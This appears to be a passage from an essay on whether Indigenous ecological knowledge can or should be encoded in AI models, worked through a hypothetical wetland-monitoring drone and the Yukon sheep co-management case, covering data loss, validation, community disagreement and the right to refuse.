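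- **a label:** the team marks its photographs of each wetland "healthy" or "unhealthy", and the model learns to predict his answer
- **a feature,** which is one of the model's inputs: his yearly rating helps to predict how many geese will come
- **a constraint,** which is a rule the software must follow: it never recommends spraying weeds where turtles are nesting

These choices give the elder different roles. If a model can reproduce his labels, a manager may stop asking him. Using his rating as a feature keeps him involved, because the model needs a new one every year. A constraint can include a rule about how people should treat the wetland, but only if those who hold the rule can state it in advance and are willing to write it down.

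### Who wants what

The case for encoding is that a model trained only on scientific data will have the same gaps as those data. *Incorporating Indigenous Knowledge Systems into AI Governance* (2024), an early version of a paper later published in *AI and Ethics*, proposes adding traditional ecological knowledge about animals and their habitats to conservation models. It also suggests including *mauri*, the Māori idea of a life force, in models for managing water. The paper does not explain how software would represent mauri, and it does not test whether these additions improve any model.

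Most of the paper is about governing AI. It draws on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship over the natural world, and *hózhó*, a Navajo principle of harmony and balance that covers physical, mental, spiritual and social well-being. It uses these principles to derive requirements such as Indigenous-led bodies to oversee data, environmental assessments at every stage of development, and Indigenous-led tribunals for people whom AI has harmed. The published version, *Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance* (Ray and Ray, 2026), also examines where these values fit or clash with common AI principles such as fairness and transparency.

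Many of these requirements also appear in other AI ethics guidelines. A more distinctive one could come from *utu*, or reciprocity, which the 2024 version mentions as a possible source of tension. Under utu, someone who harms the environment must restore the balance. If a drone project drove geese from a wetland, its operators would have to repair the wetland as well as apologize. The paper acknowledges that this would be hard to apply to AI, because developers can't always predict or undo the harm.

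Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026) reports that Ray and Ray regard their proposals as theoretical until communities have tested or changed them. In the same article, Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert on Indigenous data sovereignty in New Zealand, objects that comparing kaitiakitanga and hózhó as equivalent units turns two distinct principles into generic "Indigenous knowledge" and loses the specific content of each. The 2024 version contains an example that supports the concern about lost detail. It credits kaitiakitanga with guiding the restoration of the Whitefish River in New Zealand, but cites a report on the Whitefish Lake watershed, which is in Montana.

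The Abundant Intelligences programme, a collaboration between partners in Canada and New Zealand, aims to do more than set new rules for existing systems. *Abundant intelligences* (2024) argues that AI development rests on Western rationalist ideas, which exclude many ways of knowing and are too narrow a basis for defining intelligence. The programme's partners therefore design and prototype computing practices with local Indigenous communities. In the wetland example, they might begin by asking whether a system should score wetlands at all, or instead remind families which places they have not visited. The paper sets out a research programme, so it can't show whether a redesigned system would monitor a wetland better.

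Nicole Horseherder, a Diné (Navajo) environmental activist who co-founded a non-profit that protects water in Arizona, rejects the idea that Indigenous knowledge can become part of a machine. According to Mongabay, she does not regard this knowledge as data to be harvested, and cannot see how people could translate something built over thousands of years into a technology that is still changing. She says AI may provide information about Indigenous communities but "will never be an extension of our existence".

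Indigenous people hold different positions on AI. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) describe Indigenous researchers and organisations that collaborate on AI systems, reconfigure them or adapt them to their own priorities.

### The line between Indigenous and scientific knowledge

Anyone who adds "Indigenous knowledge" to a model must first decide what belongs in that category. In *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge*, Agrawal (1995) argued that nobody could reliably separate the two. He was responding to development experts who wanted to store Indigenous knowledge in national and international archives. They usually distinguished it from science by its subject matter, its methods and its ties to a particular place.

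Agrawal found exceptions to each distinction. Indigenous knowledge includes abstract ideas as well as practical skills, and science affects almost every part of daily life in the West. Peruvian farmers classify potatoes much as taxonomists classify plants. Philosophers have repeatedly failed to find a method that separates science from everything else. Western technical solutions had also failed in poor countries because they ignored local conditions, which suggests that these solutions depended on their own context. People on both sides of the supposed divide had been learning from each other since at least the fifteenth century.

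The wetland elder's judgement could easily combine science and Indigenous knowledge too. He may have read last year's water tests and watched the drone footage before making it, just as the students at Mitú used a scientific field guide for the Pamiwã calendar. If so, his answer would not fit correctly in a dataset with one column for science and another for Indigenous knowledge.

A people's claim to control what it knows doesn't depend on its knowledge of plants being different in kind from a botanist's. Agrawal's own position is slightly awkward, since he doubts that a group can own knowledge over a long period, yet concludes that those who hold it must be able to decide how to save and use it, and who else may use it. He reasons on practical grounds that free access tends to benefit people who are already powerful, such as drug companies that use local knowledge of plants.

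The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy paid more attention to what happens inside government. *Reevaluating the Co-Management Success Story* (Nadasdy, 2003) summarises his argument, from a 1999 article, that projects to "integrate" Indigenous knowledge assume it is useful only if it fits existing wildlife management. Researchers therefore treat it as a new kind of data, turning people's beliefs, values and relationships into numbers and lines on maps, and whatever managers can't use tends to disappear.

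The 2003 article gives an example from the Kluane First Nation in Canada's Yukon territory. Biologists partly blamed bad weather for a decline in wild sheep. Some Kluane elders and hunters found this disrespectful to the sheep, because it implied the animals were too stupid to look after themselves in their own homeland. A population model has no obvious place for that view. Similarly, a team working on wetland health would probably drop "families have stopped coming" before it dropped "weeds have covered the water".

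### What the label loses

The argument that encoding strips knowledge of its context has three steps:

1. The elder's judgement depends on the place, his duties to it and rules about who may speak or act for it.
2. The label keeps only his answer.
3. Someone far away can therefore use the answer without understanding the reasons or following the rules.

Agrawal made a similar case against archives. He thought they would separate knowledge from the way of life that kept it useful, fix it in one form when it was always changing, and give control to the experts who catalogued it. He compared them with seed banks, which many biologists had come to see as a poor way to preserve genetic variety. A training dataset has the same problems. After a wet year, the elder might judge the same wetland differently, but a model trained on his earlier labels would still apply his old judgement. The team could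 ask him for new labels every year, which would also keep him involved.

The best reply also comes from Agrawal, who points out that nothing makes sense without a context, and that people can only choose which context to emphasise. Losing information is a problem only if the decision depends on it. For example, a water test leaves out most of what is true about a wetland, but it can still show whether the water is safe to drink.

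Nadasdy accepts that some knowledge survives translation into data. Douglas Dickson, a hunter, told a meeting that he could count 600 sheep from one mountain near the White River in 1953, and the same number there twenty years later. A biologist could put those figures in a table, but the table would leave out what the sheep meant to Dickson.

In the wetland example, suppose the drone model learns to recognise weeds perfectly but cannot detect bad-tasting water or neglect. It would correctly identify six of the 12 unhealthy wetlands and all 28 healthy ones:

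Recall = 6 / 12 = 50%

Accuracy = (6 + 28) / 40 = 85%

Whether the missing half matters depends on what people want to decide:

| Decision | Does the loss matter? |
|---|---|
| Where to spray weeds first | No, because the model finds all six weedy wetlands |
| Where people can safely drink | Yes, because it misses all three with bad-tasting water |
| Where elders should take young people next | Yes, because it misses all three neglected wetlands |
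| Whether the wetlands as a whole are recovering | Yes, because it counts six unhealthy wetlands as healthy |

The team could avoid much of this trouble by changing the label from "unhealthy" to "weeds cover the water". The label would then describe what the same model detects, and people would not mistake a weed map for a complete assessment of health. If the elder agreed, the team could record taste and family visits separately.

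The reply is weaker when people are not allowed to share the reasons for a judgement. Suppose the elder calls a wetland unhealthy because of something that only certain people are allowed to know. The team would have a label it could not interpret, and the model might link it to an irrelevant feature, such as a nearby road. And if only one family has the right to speak for that wetland, publishing even an accurate score without the family's agreement would break that rule.

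### Science as the permanent judge

Another argument is that Indigenous knowledge counts only after scientists have confirmed it. Agrawal noticed this view even among admirers of Indigenous knowledge, who praised local farming and medicine but wanted scientists to test them first. Nadasdy shows how such a requirement worked on the Ruby Range Sheep Steering Committee, formed in the Yukon in 1995 after the Kluane First Nation warned that Dall sheep were declining. Its members included First Nations, government biologists, environmental groups and outfitters who take trophy hunters into the mountains.

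Hunters told the committee that there had once been many more sheep, and Kluane members said the decline had begun in the 1960s. The first aerial survey was in 1974, and surveys became fairly regular only in 1979. This put the elders in an impossible position:

1. Biologists wanted the elders' knowledge because it went back further than the surveys.
2. They would base a decision on it only if they could verify it independently.
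3. The evidence they would accept as verification came from surveys.
4. There were no surveys for the earlier years, so the elders' knowledge could not count for the period in which it was most useful.

The committee set its target for the sheep population at 1,314, the number from 1980, because that was the highest the biologists had ever counted. Kluane members thought this was far too low but had to accept it. Elders were also worried about sheep near the White River, but the committee left that area out because the biologists had little data from there.

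A wetland team could repeat this mistake while preparing its training data. Suppose scientists survey the plants and water at all 12 wetlands labelled unhealthy. They confirm the labels for the six with weeds and the three with bad-tasting water, but find nothing wrong at the three neglected ones. If the team deletes those three labels as errors, the model can learn only what the scientific survey already measures.

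A good reply is that every claim needs some kind of check, whoever makes it. George Wenzel argues in *Traditional Ecological Knowledge and Inuit* (1999) that traditional knowledge should be analyzed by the same rules as other information, although researchers should take greater ethical care with it because it is often tied to individuals. Excusing it from checks could also be condescending, since it would imply that elders can't be wrong or can't defend what they say.

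Even under the same rules, scientists need not always do the checking. Agrawal writes that all knowledge is eventually subject to validation by a community of peers, and other elders are the wetland elder's peers. They could visit the three neglected wetlands and say whether they agree with the elder, as in the multiple evidence base approach. The interviewee in UN-REDD's *How AI and Indigenous systems can protect forests, ancestral culture* likewise calls for research methods suited to Indigenous systems, and says current attempts to combine them with academic ones are failing.

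Elders and scientists could also agree on a test that either side might fail. They might predict how many turtles each wetland will have in two years, then go back and count. If turtles declined much more at the neglected wetlands than at the 28 healthy ones, the scientists would have reason to think their survey had missed something. Three wetlands would be weak evidence, so they would need to repeat the test elsewhere. The test would also check only the elder's prediction. If he means that people have failed in their duty to the place, a turtle count cannot prove him right or wrong.

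Nadasdy also found that the committee's biologists did not apply their standard evenly. In July 1996 their aerial survey found 147 fewer sheep than the year before, a fall of almost 26%. An outfitter's guides then counted about 100 sheep in an area where the survey had found none. The biologists accepted the guides' count and concluded that the survey was wrong, although the outfitter had a financial reason to report more sheep. Kluane members felt that the biologists had trusted the outfitter in a way they refused to trust elders.

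There were scientific reasons to treat the two cases differently. The outfitter's count was from the same year and used the same map areas as the survey, while the elders were describing a population from decades before. The biologists also had reason to doubt their own survey, because they had flown it later than usual and snow still covered parts of the mountains. But combining the counts still took guesswork. The biologists had to assume that 100 sheep had left the area and then come back, and they were willing to do so for the outfitter. Nadasdy does not claim that every such committee works this way.

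### Disagreement within a community

A dataset labelled "community knowledge" can also hide disagreements within the community. Agrawal criticises writers who treat Indigenous knowledge as especially female, because some Indigenous societies restrict what women may learn or see. He urges researchers to recognise differences within groups. Horseherder told Mongabay that Navajo people in high deserts, river valleys and dry country have their own local knowledge. A single "Navajo" label would combine observations from very different places.

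Suppose five people judge another wetland. Three who hunt geese there call it healthy, but two women who collect turtles there call it unhealthy because the mud has become too hard to dig. Many labelling projects settle such differences by majority vote, so the model would learn that the wetland is healthy. The women's judgement would be lost from the data, although they may be the only people who would have noticed the hard mud.

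People's accounts may also differ because they have been to different places. Nadasdy explains that no two Kluane hunters use exactly the same places, and that their hunting areas differ significantly in size, shape and location, so their counts naturally vary. If one hunter sees 20 geese at the north end of a wetland and another sees 400 at the south end, both can be right, but the average of 210 describes neither end. One biologist, however, took the variation among Kluane hunters as a sign that their knowledge was "too fluid and dependent upon individuals".

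The team could therefore keep each person's answer with the place, the date and the use they had in mind. A manager could then see that the wetland was good for geese and bad for turtles. This would not suit every disagreement, because recording which clan or family disagreed could cause harm. Some of the women's reasons might also be restricted to women, and a male engineer should not see them even if they would improve the model.

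Defenders of collective decisions can reply that no people is unanimous and that outsiders should not expect it to be. Canada's government makes decisions although Canadians disagree, and a First Nation's council can do the same. If a company could ignore the council whenever it found one unhappy member, it could use any disagreement as an excuse to overrule the whole people.

This reply is convincing about who may decide, but the majority could still be wrong about the turtles. The council can choose one course of action while both answers stay in the dataset. The council should also hear from people outside its own offices, a need the partners in the wild rice project recognised when one organisation said its representatives could not decide alone.

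### True results and the right to decide

All three arguments combine a question about knowledge, such as whether a wetland is unhealthy and why, with a question about authority, such as who may close the wetland, burn it or let hunters in.

Even if a drone model is always right about weeds, a government agency has no right to spray a sacred wetland without permission. Now suppose a people's own council, acting with full authority, closes a wetland to hunters because the turtles are disappearing. If pollution from an upstream mine is killing the turtles, the closure is legitimate but will not solve the problem, and the council needs better evidence.

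Nadasdy writes that some biologists involved with the sheep committee may have trusted the elders' accounts but still could not have supported a hunting ban based on them. Outfitters and others could have accused the biologists of being biased and unscientific, and the biologists might have lost their jobs. The outfitters had considerable political influence. When the committee began, at least two members of the territory's legislature were former outfitters, and one of them led the government.

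The committee made 24 recommendations. Outfitters could kill up to 2% of the sheep, while other residents and First Nation hunters would voluntarily take none. By spring 1998 the authorities had acted on only one recommendation, a limit on all-terrain vehicles that they were already considering. One outfitter had killed 17 sheep after promising to take no more than 12. Many biologists still called the process a success because opposing groups had talked civilly and agreed on a plan. Most Kluane members considered it a failure because nothing had changed for the sheep.

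Better translation would not have fixed this, because the committee had already expressed everyone's knowledge in forms the biologists could use. An AI model could have combined the hunters' memories with the surveys to estimate the earlier population, perhaps with wide uncertainty. That might have answered the biologists' scientific doubts, but the outfitters would still have opposed a ban.

The Alaska Beluga Whale Committee had more success than the Yukon committee. *Integration or co-optation?* found several signs that it had successfully combined Indigenous and scientific knowledge. The study reports that Native hunters helped form hypotheses, collect samples and interpret data, although they often saw science as a tool of state control. It attributes the success to a membership structure that genuinely shared power and to regular formal and informal contact between hunters and scientists.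 Power-sharing may not explain the whole difference, because the two committees dealt with different animals and different politics.

Whyte (2013), a philosopher at Michigan State University, recommends long-term processes for people to work out what different approaches to knowledge mean for their stewardship goals. For the wetlands, that could mean a yearly meeting where the elder, the turtle collectors and the scientists compare their results before the council decides what to do. They could use a model's output in that meeting without having the model produce the final score.

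### Refusal as a result of co-design

People who jointly design a project must be able to decide against building a model, not only influence its details. The researchers at Jarrangbarnmi agreed in advance to abandon any method that Traditional Owners did not endorse, and the Magnetawan team sorted its photographs by hand rather than release them for use with AI.

Refusal can be partial. The wetland elder and his council might:

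- let the drone map weeds but not judge whether a wetland is healthy
- allow the team to use his labels for one season and then ask again
- let him give his judgement at the yearly meeting, with nobody recording it
- keep the drone away from some wetlands, or from all of them

Some people may object that knowledge of how to care for wetlands belongs to all humanity, especially when it could help save a species. Agrawal anticipated this argument. He accepted that outsiders would pay more for knowledge if its holders controlled it, but replied that free access does not benefit everyone equally. In an emergency, the team could ask the elder for help with that one wetland without training a model on everything he knows.

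Refusal also has disadvantages for the people who refuse. Taiuru told Mongabay that Indigenous communities need to take part in decisions about AI and that "if we don't speak out, we will be left behind". Taiuru still wants them to decide "what data should never be used in AI". If an agency acts only on what appears in its database, an elder who keeps his judgement out of it may have no influence. But the Kluane elders let the committee record what they knew, and it still set a target they thought was too low.

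The elder's knowledge can also affect a decision without entering the model. The council and the agency could agree to use the drone to find weeds, but not to call a wetland healthy until the elder and the families responsible for it have visited and agreed. The three neglected wetlands would then stay on the list for action even though no camera could detect what was wrong. This would take more time than reading a score and would depend on the agency keeping its word.

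An Indigenous council and an elder may disagree about whether to contribute knowledge to a model. If the council approves but the elder refuses, he should be able to keep his own knowledge out of it, although others could still offer theirs. If he wants to take part but the council objects, his consent may not be enough, because some of what he knows belongs to the whole people. The team building the model should settle these rules before it asks anyone to label data.

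The team also has to fund the work in a way that leaves people free to refuse. If the elder's wages and the rangers' fuel depend on delivering a trained model, they will find it hard to say no. The budget could pay for the wetland visits whatever the council decides about AI, and the team could ask the funder in advance to accept a season of visits without a model as a completed project.
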